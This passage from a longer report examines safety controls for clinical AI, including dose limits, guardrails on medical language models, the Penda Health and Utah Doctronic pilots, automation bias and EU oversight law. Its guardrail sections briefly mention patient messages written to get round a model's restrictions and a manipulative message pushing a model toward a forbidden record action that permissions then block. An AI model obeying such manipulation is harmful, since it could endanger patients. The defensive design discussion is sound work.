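This design is harder to apply to sepsis. Engineers can specify a safe response to low glucose, but Festor and colleagues point out that sepsis treatment has neither an expert consensus on safe limits nor a high-performance simulator for exploring them. A hospital can stop an AI from recommending a few obviously dangerous doses, but it does not yet have a simple controller it could trust to treat the patient afterwards, so the fallback has to be a doctor.

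### When a rule blocks the right treatment

The main objection to fixed limits is that nobody can foresee every patient. Festor and colleagues themselves give the example of bleeding around the brain, after which arteries may go into spasm and doctors may use vasopressors to raise blood pressure well above normal so that enough blood gets through. A rule based on scenario B could stop the treatment such a patient needs. Even ordinary targets are uncertain. Intensive-care doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg in sepsis, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that a single target is increasingly hard to defend.

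If a rule wrongly stops the AI from recommending a dose, the doctor misses a piece of advice but can still prescribe the dose, whereas wrongly blocking the doctor's own order can delay urgent treatment. Limits on the AI can therefore be stricter than limits on clinicians. A warning that clinicians can dismiss after giving a reason is often enough, and an absolute block makes sense only for doses that no patient could need.

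Festor and colleagues' counts help show which warnings would interrupt doctors too often. Doctors gave the maximum vasopressor dose in only 2.5% of the cases of high blood pressure, so a warning for scenario B would rarely interrupt them, even if every one of those decisions was deliberate. The patients given this dose tended to be sicker, and Festor and colleagues suspect that some had stayed on high doses by mistake, an error the warning should catch. In scenario A, doctors left low blood pressure largely untreated in 54% of cases, often in patients who were less ill, and may have judged it tolerable. The data also probably included some dying patients for whom doctors had decided against further treatment. A rule that interrupts more than half of such decisions is probably too broad, and staff would soon learn to dismiss it.

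Hospitals can make some exceptions in advance. A doctor could record a higher pressure target for the patient with the brain haemorrhage, and the software would adjust its limits to match. The exception should expire after a day or so unless someone renews it, because a limit that stays raised after the spasm has passed no longer protects the patient.

An automatic pump with no doctor nearby leaves less room for this, since a mistaken block may go uncorrected for hours. It is safer to keep unusual patients out of automatic mode. The FDA asks manufacturers to identify the patients for whom a device is unsuitable, and the device can check for them when it applies the FDA's entrance criteria. These measures still miss patients whose unusual condition nobody has recognised, and for them a limit may be too strict or too loose.

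## Keeping medical language models within limits

A dose is easy to limit because it is a number. The AI Clinician in the previous section could choose from only 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor, so researchers could define the hazardous ones and count how often each came up. A language model that builds its answers from 50,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, can produce about 10^470 different 100-token replies. Most would be nonsense, but nobody can list the dangerous ones in advance and block them.

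A reply can also do harm through what it leaves out. Software can check a dose against a limit, but it has no text to flag when a warning is missing. The AI scribe that dropped the word "null" from a test result wrote a sentence that looked normal. The *AI Airlock Hallucination Simulation Report*, from the UK medicines regulator (MHRA), explains that these models produce plausible-sounding text with no guarantee that it is true, so a reader cannot count on a mistake looking odd.

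The same question can also get different answers. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually picks one partly at random. Suppose 1 in 200 replies to a certain question is dangerous. A tester who asks it 20 times has a 90% chance of seeing only safe replies, but a service that receives it 10,000 times will send about 50 dangerous ones. Developers can make the software always pick the most likely token, but a patient who words the question differently may still get a different answer.

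### One message about a new medicine

Suppose a clinic lets a language model answer patients' questions about their medicines. A 68-year-old woman writes that trimethoprim, an antibiotic she started yesterday for a urine infection, is making her feel sick, and she asks whether she can take it with her arthritis tablets. The tablets are methotrexate, which she takes once a week. Together the drugs can stop her bone marrow from making blood cells, which can be fatal. A safe reply tells her not to take both and to speak to a clinician today. Telling her to take the antibiotic with food and finish the course would be reasonable for most patients but unsafe for her.

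The clinic's first control is to restrict the model's scope. The model may explain medicines that patients already take, but it may not diagnose or change treatment. This keeps it from answering a question about a new lump, for example. The restriction doesn't protect the woman, because her question is within the permitted scope.

Restricting a model's scope is also harder than it sounds. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for diagnostic conversations, that interviewed patients by text but had instructions not to give individual medical advice. Because worried patients press for answers and a model trained to be helpful may oblige, the researchers added a guardrail agent that checked each reply before the patient saw it. The agent rewrote any reply that contained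 individual medical advice, making up to three attempts.

AMIE gave no individual advice in 90% of 60 consultations with actors. Under the same rule against it, nurse practitioners and physician assistants gave none in 91.7% of theirs, and primary care doctors, who are used to giving advice as they go, gave none in 71.7%. A single evaluator judged each consultation, and it was unclear exactly what counted as individual advice. When three people labelled 1,309 replies from earlier conversations, they agreed on 80% of them. In one borderline reply, AMIE suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood-pressure readings.

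The second control is software that checks the message before the model answers it. It can look for signs of an emergency, such as a swollen tongue after a first dose, or for a question about somebody else's child. In this case it should flag that "arthritis tablets" does not name a drug and prompt her to say which ones she takes. It cannot detect a symptom or medicine that she never mentions. The same check can screen for messages deliberately worded to get around the model's restrictions, although it will detect familiar attempts more reliably than new ones.

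Next, the software retrieves text from approved sources, such as patient leaflets and the clinic's own guidance, and instructs the model to answer from it. Retrieval makes invented facts less likely, and staff can correct a faulty answer by correcting the document it came from. But retrieval does not detect errors. If the search matches "trimethoprim" and "sick", it may return the paragraph on nausea instead of the one on methotrexate. The model would then still give the bad reply, even though it repeated its source accurately.

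### Checking names and doses against a database

Once the model has drafted a reply, ordinary software can pick out each drug and dose and look them up. This catches a tenfold overdose, or a drug that appears in the reply but not in the question or the record. The software can also look up every pair of drugs on the patient's list, which would catch trimethoprim with methotrexate. However, the clinic's list may not include methotrexate prescribed by a hospital specialist.

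In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings*, Hakim, Painter and colleagues (2024) tested a check of this kind on reports of suspected side effects. The drug company GSK, which funded the work, receives many such reports in Japanese and needs them in English. The researchers trained a language model to translate them and had drug-safety experts review 210 of its translations. About 60% contained a wrong drug name or wrong information about a drug, at least two-thirds had a wrong or missing side effect or outcome, and the experts considered only 35% clinically accurate. The model was small and is now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models.

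One guardrail listed the drugs in the Japanese report and in the English translation, treated brand and generic names as the same drug, and flagged any name that appeared in only one of the two. In a random sample of 20 cases, it caught every drug name the model had invented. But even if each case had contained one invented name, a perfect score on so few cases would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%. The guardrail did miss misspelled names when the correct spelling appeared elsewhere in the same text. The same method left many side-effect terms unmatched, even in human translations, perhaps because people describe side effects in everyday words.

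A second guardrail screened incoming documents by measuring how much each differed from past reports. Hakim and colleagues tested it by mixing in 25 unsuitable documents, including encyclopaedia articles and fake reports. Given one unsuitable document and one genuine report, the guardrail would score the unsuitable one as more different from past reports about 80% of the time.

The third highlighted words that the model was unsure of, using a measure called entropy:

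H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. If the model gives one token 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy H is about 0.24. If it gives four tokens 25% each, H is 2. The accurate translations tended to have higher average entropy than the inaccurate ones, although reviewers would expect more errors where entropy is high. Highlighting could therefore have drawn a reviewer's attention away from the mistakes.

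Whether a reply is safe often depends on the patient. Trimethoprim, for example, is an ordinary prescription for most people but can be dangerous for someone who takes methotrexate. *MedGuardBench* (2026) tests for this with 5,001 clinical scenarios about 87 common medicines. Removing the patient's details hardly changed the accuracy of general models, medical models or existing guardrails, so they were barely using those details. Guardrails trained with the details were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than ones trained in the same way without them, and raised far fewer false alarms. A general-purpose guardrail bought by a clinic may therefore not take the patient's medication list into account.

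### A second model as reviewer

A second language model can check the draft against the message and the record for errors and omissions, including omissions that no rule describes. Because it is a separate program that can block the draft, it also counts as a controller in the ISO/IEC sense. But its answers vary too, and it may miss the same things as the first model (see "Testing whether the controls work").

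Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya where a model reviews people's work, provides some evidence of how much such a reviewer catches. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised year of practice. A tool called AI Consult sends the officers' notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in each visit. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, or red for a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. The clinician can then change the plan or keep it.

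In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) compared the colours with the judgement of independent doctors who read the notes. The doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final colour for treatment was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colours were informative, but green did not reliably mean that the treatment was free of errors. Part of the mismatch may come from the doctors, whose agreement with each other about errors was only fair.

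### Clinicians' errors and patients' outcomes

Korom and colleagues also measured the effects of AI Consult. In early 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the model ran silently and recorded the alerts they would have seen. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits, and 108 doctors rated 5,666 of them without knowing who had used the tool. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

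During the first month, the tool made little difference. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then sped up the software, coached its staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors in the first month, a difference that could have been chance, and 12.7% fewer afterwards. The later result is therefore due to the alerts and the coaching together.

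In a later trial in 16 Penda clinics, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). The main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' work, as rated by experts | 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high, and of an appropriate treatment plan 1.71 times as high |
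| Patients' outcomes | 3.8% not feeling better after about a week with AI, 4.3% without | Treatment failure in 2.2% with AI, 2.0% without |
| Clear effect on patients? | No, and only about 39% answered the follow-up call | No, adjusted odds ratio 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08) |

The trial's raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but the odds of failure were 23% lower after adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians. Some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. The confidence interval runs from a 45% reduction in the odds to an 8% increase, so the trial rules out a large harm in relative terms but does not establish a benefit.

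Ratings improved, but outcomes did not clearly improve. One possible reason is that most patients recover from the infections common in primary care, so a failure rate of 2% leaves little room for improvement. Another is that the experts rated written notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more (about 600 characters compared with 490 by the end of the first study), which can make the same care look better. In the trial, direct measures such as correct use of antibiotics did not differ between the groups, which fits the second explanation, although the numbers were small.

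Averages can also hide rare benefits. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits the tool with helping her catch a sign of a heart defect in an infant, which a specialist then confirmed. She says she would have missed it on any other day.

Experts reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and considered 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinicians' decision to follow or ignore it was justified in only 28.4%. How readily clinicians accept wrong advice is a separate problem (see "Giving clinicians an override they can use").

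None of the trial's 33 serious adverse events appeared to result from the tool. In the 2025 study, no safety report showed that the tool's advice had caused harm, but some showed that it had failed to prevent harm. In one case, it did not flag an unsuitable drug that a clinician prescribed in early pregnancy. In another, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after the model produced several red alerts. Clinicians could not reliably see alerts at that stage of the rollout, and nobody knows whether anyone saw these.

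### Approval by a clinician

The clinic can pass a message to a clinician when any of the earlier checks fails. Rules outside the model should trigger this, because models often answered when they should have declined in the abstention tests described earlier. For the woman with arthritis, the word "methotrexate" in her message or record could alone trigger the handoff.

A stricter arrangement is to have a clinician review every draft, as in the AMIE study. After each interview, AMIE wrote a note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor read both alongside the full transcript, edited them and decided whether to send the message. This review took about 40% less time than doctors had spent on entire text consultations in an earlier study. The doctors accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios.

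The approval step did not reliably improve the drafts. Independent evaluators judged that the doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in about 7% of scenarios and made it worse in about 22%, and they rated the doctors' final decisions favourably in only half. Vedadi and colleagues suspect that standards for judging human notes work poorly for long AI-written ones, so the ratings may overstate the harm. The doctors did correct invented details they came across. In one note, AMIE had left out a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so considered an inflamed gallbladder less likely, an error that could be found by checking the transcript.

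A transcript cannot show how a patient would have answered a question that nobody asked. AMIE covered 64% of the warning symptoms on the examiners' lists, more than either group of clinicians, though even good clinicians would not ask about all of them. The study also used actors instead of patients, and the clinicians had no training in this unusual way of working. It shows that the arrangement is workable, but provides little evidence of how many dangerous messages a busy doctor would approve at the end of a shift.

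### Limited permissions and the Utah pilot

Stronger limits are necessary when a model can write to a patient's record or issue orders, because its mistakes then become actions. The clinic can let the model read the medication list and propose an entry, while the record system rejects any command from it to prescribe or delete. This limit has to be in the record system rather than in the model's instructions, because a manipulative message may cause the model to attempt a forbidden action, which the record system will still reject. However, permissions do not detect mistakes, so the system will accept a wrong action of a permitted kind.

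In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot of this approach in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company follows a contract with safety and privacy protections.

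The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew a medicine for 30, 60 or 90 days only if a licensed clinician has already prescribed it. The AI may not start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or handle controlled drugs. The list of eligible medicines contains about 190 drugs and no injections. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the AI checks for warning signs and drug interactions, and defers to a clinician when it finds something unusual or is uncertain. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a Doctronic doctor, according to the pharmacy-benefits company Healthesystems.

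Oversight is due to loosen in three phases. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. This phase ends after the first 250 patients according to Healthesystems, but after the first 250 decisions for each class of drug according to Medical Economics. In the second phase, doctors review decisions afterwards. Healthesystems describes a review of every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample, which would miss most individual errors. The pilot was still in the first phase after seven months, so the published results do not show the AI working alone.

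Those results cover the first five months. Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and escalated 28. Reviewing doctors agreed with about 66 of the 72 renewals and wanted more information for the other 6 or so. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* gives a laboratory result as an example. Doctors considered about 19 of the 28 escalations appropriate and 9 too cautious.

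A second doctor then reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. At least one doctor approved 97% of all recommended renewals. This figure is biased in the system's favor, because nobody rechecked the renewals that the first doctor had accepted, so the second review could only raise the approval rate. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, and they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss anything it had failed to ask about. The state has begun an independent review.

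A patient's medical record could fill some of these gaps. In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* examined whether the pilot should require access to it, and assessed the advantages relative to the information American clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. That comparison is fair, since clinicians' renewals are not always thorough either. But a clinician who knows the patient may remember what the form leaves out.

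About three months into the pilot, the Office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its AI and its doctors as minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found potential weaknesses, but the Office considered harm to ordinary users unlikely and said that hard stops prevented the unauthorised supply of controlled drugs. In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the pilot's immediate suspension, saying it had learned of the project only after the pilot had begun. The Board and the Office have since formed a joint working group.

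Doctronic's co-founder says the company can tune the system to approve more of the requests that doctors thought it had escalated too cautiously. As with the X-ray threshold, the company should check the error rate among these additional renewals, since they come from the cases the system had flagged as doubtful.

### Can anyone measure how strong a guardrail is?

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York argues that nobody can readily measure or predict the strength of guardrails. If so, a clinic cannot show that its guardrails keep a model within its failure bound. An engineer can test a fuse and state the current at which it melts, but a text guardrail has no comparable figure because its miss rate depends on what patients write, which model is behind it and what people count as a harmful reply. The evidence above gives this argument some support, since raters disagreed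 about what counts as medical advice and doctors disagreed about what counts as an error. Even the number of failures to catch is therefore uncertain.

*Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) examines how to measure safety when one model judges another's output. Three of the four researchers work at the York centre. The paper notes that hospitals may want language models to take over understaffed tasks, some of which, such as triage after surgery, are safety-critical.

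A check does not have to be perfect to reduce risk. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, accepts that nobody can assure the accuracy of a machine-learning system's picture of the world, so he proposes guards and several layers of defence. Suppose 10 in 1,000 drafts are harmful, a drug check misses 30% of them and a reviewing model misses 40%. If the misses are unrelated, 1.2 harmful replies per 1,000 get through. If the reviewer misses everything that the drug check misses, 3 get through. Either result is much better than 10, provided that staff do not become less careful because the checks exist. But the layers may still not reduce harm enough, because whether the system meets its bound can depend on how much the misses overlap, as with the paired X-ray models in the previous section.

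It is most convincing for narrow checks. A clinic can run a thousand replies with known errors through its drug lookup and count the misses, and the result should hold until the database or the way people write drug names changes. A reviewing model's ability to notice "anything missing" is much harder to measure, and an update to either model may alter it. When calculating its failure bound, the clinic would be wise to include only the checks it has measured and treat the rest as extra protection. For the woman with arthritis, the most dependable control may be a rule that sends every message from a patient on methotrexate to a pharmacist, although this fails if nobody has recorded the drug.

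## Giving clinicians an override they can use

Most of the controls described so far end by handing the decision to a person. A radiologist reads the film that the AI does not clear, a nurse takes over the pump, and a pharmacist answers the woman on methotrexate. Each of them is allowed to override the AI, meaning reject or replace its output, but permission does not ensure that they can do so in practice. For example, a doctor may be allowed to reject any AI-written letter but have only ten seconds to read each one, which is too little time to judge it.

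Sometimes nobody is in a position to override the AI. In the example hospital, radiologists can overrule the X-ray reader's flags, but they do not normally see the films it clears, so they cannot correct a wrong clearance at the time. A hospital therefore needs to know, for each kind of error, who will look at the case while there is still time to change the outcome.

### What an override needs

An override works only if six conditions hold. The clinician has to notice that something may be wrong. She needs information that does not come from the AI, time to use it, the skill to reach a better answer, and the authority to act on that answer. Finally, her action has to take effect. If each condition holds 90% of the time and the failures are unrelated, all six hold only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The true figure would probably be somewhat higher, because the failures tend to occur together, for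 example during a bad night shift.

The conditions look different in different jobs:

| | Radiologist reading a flagged X-ray | Intensive-care nurse with an automatic noradrenaline pump | Clinician approving AI drafts of messages to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The marked spot looks like an ordinary blood vessel | The dose has doubled in an hour, although the blood pressure is steady | Nothing looks odd, because the error is a missing warning |
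| Independent information | The film itself and last year's film | The patient's skin, pulse and urine output | The patient's own message and medication list, if the screen shows them |
| Time | About two minutes | A few minutes at most once the pressure falls | One minute, if 60 drafts arrive in an hour |
| Skill | Reading chest films without help | Setting the dose by hand | Knowing which drugs are dangerous together |
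| Authority | Her signature decides the report | She may need a doctor's order to change the dose | She can reject a draft but perhaps not slow the queue |
| Action that takes effect | Her report cancels any scan that the flag has triggered | The pump switches to manual mode at a safe rate | The software keeps the rejected draft from going out |

The radiologist is in the best position of the three to override the AI, but her judgment may not be independent, since she may have seen the AI's mark before she formed her own opinion. The nurse may notice a problem late and have little time to respond, because the pump can mask a patient's decline until it reaches its maximum dose.

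The clinician with the queue has the least chance to use an override. If she has an hour for 60 drafts and needs two minutes to compare each one with the message and the record, she can check 30 and has to approve the other 30 without checking them. Whoever sets the length of the queue in effect decides how many drafts go unchecked.

The last condition is easy to take for granted. The staff member who reviewed the false diabetes summary in London noticed the mistake and had the information and skill to correct it, but the override failed because the uncorrected version could still be saved.

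### How often clinicians accept wrong advice

Even with time and information, people tend to go along with a machine. Researchers first described this automation bias in aviation and later found it among users of clinical software. In a mammography experiment, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the system was simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists graded correctly:

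| Experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But the figures in the middle column include the help of a correct suggestion, so the drop overstates the harm compared with reading alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of a product a hospital would be likely to buy, and it is hard to say which way that biases the result. Readers should be more suspicious of a tool that is often wrong than of one that is wrong once a month, but a radiologist with a real patient has more at stake than a volunteer in an experiment.

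A newer study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), better isolates the AI's effect because the same nine readers read the same 20 scans with and without it. They were looking for aneurysms, weak bulges in the brain's arteries. Some of the AI's findings were false. For example, it had marked a harmless widening where one artery branches off another. Inexperienced readers called scans with false findings unremarkable in 63.3% of readings without the AI, but in only 23.3% with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60.0% to 46.7%, while very experienced readers stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage rests on just 30 readings, so the study is weak evidence that senior readers are immune, especially as Dratsch and colleagues found that they were not.

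Wrong advice can also be worse for clinicians than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced accuracy well below its level without AI. Correct recommendations made an accurate decision ten times as likely, presumably in terms of odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold. The article also reports that people defer more to an output when it is harder to check. The clinician with the queue may therefore defer most when the record is long, because those drafts are the hardest to check.

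Studies define automation bias differently. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, counts a response as biased if it matches the AI's incorrect suggestion. That definition includes mistakes the residents would have made without the AI. A comparison with unaided reading, as in the aneurysm study, avoids this problem.

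### Wrong advice from language models

Language models may worsen the bias because their fluent, confident wording can make an answer seem more certain than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors answered once, saw a model's response and answered again. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The odds ratio was about 46, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 5,868, so the study can show that an effect exists but gives almost no information about its size. Some doctors who kept their answers may also have been right to ignore the model. The doctors tended to rate the biased responses neutrally or negatively, which suggests that many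 of them sensed a problem. But sensing a problem is not enough to diagnose a rare disease, so the missing condition was probably skill.

The randomised trial in *A large language model for complex cardiology care* had a more encouraging result. General cardiologists assessed patients with the help of AMIE, the Google system from the previous section, and reported that 6.5% of its responses contained clinically significant hallucinations (invented content). One response described a heart-muscle abnormality that the scan report did not mention. The researchers conclude that overseeing cardiologists usually identified the hallucinations and that doctor and model together made fewer errors overall. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any hallucinations they missed.

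The two results are compatible. The cardiologists were working in their own field and could check AMIE's claims against a scan report. A doctor assessing an unfamiliar blood disease has much less to check a claim against. Oversight seems to work best when the clinician has an independent source and knows how to use it, although two studies with such different designs cannot establish this.

### Rejecting good advice

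Clinicians can also override too often. A 2024 statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, warns of both automation bias and its opposite, algorithmic aversion.

*Nothing works without the doctor* (Samhammer, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes what may be an example. Fourteen doctors at a Berlin hospital predicted which kidney-transplant patients would reject the organ or lose it within 90 days, first alone and then with an AI's recommendations. Their predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that a patient who goes on to have the problem gets a higher risk estimate than one who does not. Guessing scores 0.5. In internal testing, the AI scored 0.83 for rejection and 0.95 for loss of the organ. The doctors scored 0.64 and 0.81 alone, and 0.63 and 0.78 with the AI, so having a more accurate tool did not improve their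 predictions. In a trial cited by *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, access to GPT-4 also did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning on written cases, although the model did well by itself.

A careful clinician can make results worse by overriding an AI. Suppose the AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and a doctor overrides it in 10. If four of her overrides correct an error and six replace a right answer with a wrong one, only 93 cases end up right. A hospital that only encourages its staff to challenge the AI more often could get this result. It also needs to know whether clinicians are overriding the AI when it is wrong.

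### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A hospital can protect independent judgement by hiding the AI's output until the clinician has recorded her own assessment. A radiologist would mark the film, then see the AI's marks, then decide whether to change her report. The hospital can also use these records to measure how people respond to the AI. If radiologists change 40 of 1,000 reports, 28 for the better and 12 for the worse, the AI has produced a net gain of 16 correct reports. The hospital can't calculate this if radiologists see the AI's marks from the start.

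Clinicians who judge a case before seeing the AI's output can still be influenced by it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents reassessed mammograms after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any changes. Their reasons for changing the BI-RADS category were split fairly evenly between having overlooked a finding that the AI pointed out, trusting the AI more than their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. A resident who becomes more confident because the AI's output matches her judgement may not have looked at the image again.

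The second look takes time. At 20 seconds for each of the 7,500 films that the example hospital's radiologists read in a month, it adds about 42 hours of work, which is most of the 50-hour difference between the looser and stricter thresholds described earlier. Judging first is also impossible when the AI decides what a clinician sees. A radiologist whose list contains only flagged films already knows that the AI flagged each one. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns that such a list may also change, without her noticing, how suspicious a finding has to be before she acts on it.

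Some tools do the reverse and give advice early. The diagnostic copilot mentioned above made suggestions during simulated consultations, while doctors were still asking questions and forming their first ideas. Early advice can prompt a question the doctor would have forgotten, which is useful when the consultation cannot be repeated. But it also leaves her no independent judgement to compare the advice with, and the study reported a signal of overreliance. A reasonable compromise would be to let the tool suggest questions early but hold back its diagnosis.

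### Confirmations and recorded reasons

Software can require a clinician to confirm an AI recommendation before it takes effect. Confirmation is more useful when it asks a question the clinician can answer only by checking, because people soon press an "OK" button without reading. For instance, before sending a message about trimethoprim, the clinician might have to select the patient's other medicines from the record. This takes perhaps 15 seconds, so it makes sense for messages about medicines but not for appointment reminders.

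The riskier action should be the one that requires confirmation. For the X-ray reader, stopping automatic clearance should take one action and restarting it should take several. For a noradrenaline pump, returning to the last approved rate should take one action, and stopping the pump completely should require confirmation.

Many systems prompt clinicians for a reason when they override the AI. These reasons help a hospital find faulty advice, as the residents' answers did. But if rejecting the advice means typing a sentence and accepting it takes one click, a tired doctor has an incentive to accept. The hospital can reduce this incentive by offering a short list of reasons to choose from, and by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. Reasons given in a hurry are not very reliable, so the hospital should check a few against the records before changing the system.

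### What an override rate means

Prescribing software has warned doctors about drug interactions for decades, and doctors dismiss many of the warnings. A high override rate can be a sign of poor alerts as much as of carelessness.

Suppose doctors write 10,000 prescriptions, of which 100 are dangerous. The software flags 90 of the dangerous ones and 10% of the 9,900 safe ones, so 990 of its 1,080 alerts are false alarms. Doctors who judged every alert perfectly would override those 990, or 92%. Doctors who dismissed 92% of alerts without reading them would have the same override rate, but would let through more than 80 of the 90 dangerous prescriptions the software flagged. The hospital can tell the two groups apart only by reviewing a sample of alerts and checking whether each alert and the doctor's response to it were correct.

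The Kenyan trial of AI Consult included a review of this kind. Experts approved of most of the tool's red alerts but only a minority of the clinicians' responses, so bad alerts can explain only a small part of the problem. Some of the rest may have arisen because clinicians couldn't follow good advice, for example when the clinic had run out of the drug.

When doctors get too many alerts, the remedy is to show fewer. In the prescribing example, a stricter setting might cut false alarms from 990 to 198, but it would catch 75 of the 100 dangerous prescriptions instead of 90. Whether patients benefit depends on how doctors respond. Suppose the number of alerts under the original setting leads doctors to act on only 20% of the correct ones, so they stop 18 dangerous prescriptions. If having fewer false alarms leads them to act on 60%, they stop 45. If they still act on only 20%, they stop 15,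 and the stricter setting is worse. A hospital should therefore measure how doctors respond before and after the change, and keep the alerts for potentially fatal combinations regardless of which others it removes.

### Handing over early enough

A system that hands over control should do so while the clinician can still succeed. The time available has to cover every step:

time available ≥ time to notice + reach the patient + understand + act + see an effect

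Suppose an automatic pump has been raising a bleeding patient's noradrenaline dose and hands control to the nurse when it reaches its maximum. The patient's blood pressure starts to fall at once, leaving perhaps three minutes to act. The nurse needs 30 seconds to leave another bed, a minute to work out what the pump has been doing and another minute to start treatment, which then takes two minutes to work. That is four and a half minutes, so the handover came too late even though she did nothing wrong.

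If the pump had alerted her when the dose doubled, she might have had an hour to find the bleeding. Such alerts would cause more interruptions, because doses also double for less serious reasons. The pump could make these interruptions less disruptive by continuing treatment while it alerts the clinician, and handing over control only if the trend continues. The display of past doses described earlier would also help her understand the situation faster.

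### Keeping the skill to take over

All these designs assume that the clinician can do the task without the AI. The mammography and aneurysm experiments both suggest that experience protects against wrong advice, so the loss of practice discussed earlier would also make clinicians worse at catching the AI's errors.

Clinicians share this worry. One doctor whom Samhammer and colleagues interviewed feared that young colleagues would fall back on AI and not develop their own instinct. She preferred to treat its output as an addition to her own decision. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* raises the same concern about trainees who use a model as an answer engine, but draws largely on opinion papers and surveys. These sources reflect people's fears but don't measure how much skill anyone has lost. To measure that, researchers would need to compare clinicians' unaided performance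 before and after the AI arrived, ideally alongside a similar group that never used it. Without that group, they would struggle to tell whether a fall in performance came from the AI or from busier clinics, different patients or new staff.

Regular work without the AI can help radiologists keep their skills, but they may miss more cancers. If AI support finds about one more cancer per 1,000 women, as in PRAIM, a programme that reads 1,000 examinations unaided for practice might miss one cancer it would otherwise have found. Radiologists who judge each case before seeing the AI's output avoid most of this risk, because they practise on every case and still get the AI's help. They can also practise on past films with known diagnoses, though this takes time from current patients.

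### What Article 14 requires

In the European Union, a usable override will be a legal requirement for many AI devices. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include AI-based medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Manufacturers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it, and interpret its output correctly
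- remain aware of automation bias
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse an output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure, so that it halts in a safe state

Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*, an article by a law firm, explains that the hospital must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these duties cover most of the six conditions. Time is in neither list, though a regulator could reasonably say that oversight without time is not effective. The provision on automation bias is also weaker than it looks, because a radiologist can know that people trust machines too much and still not know which of today's suggestions is wrong.

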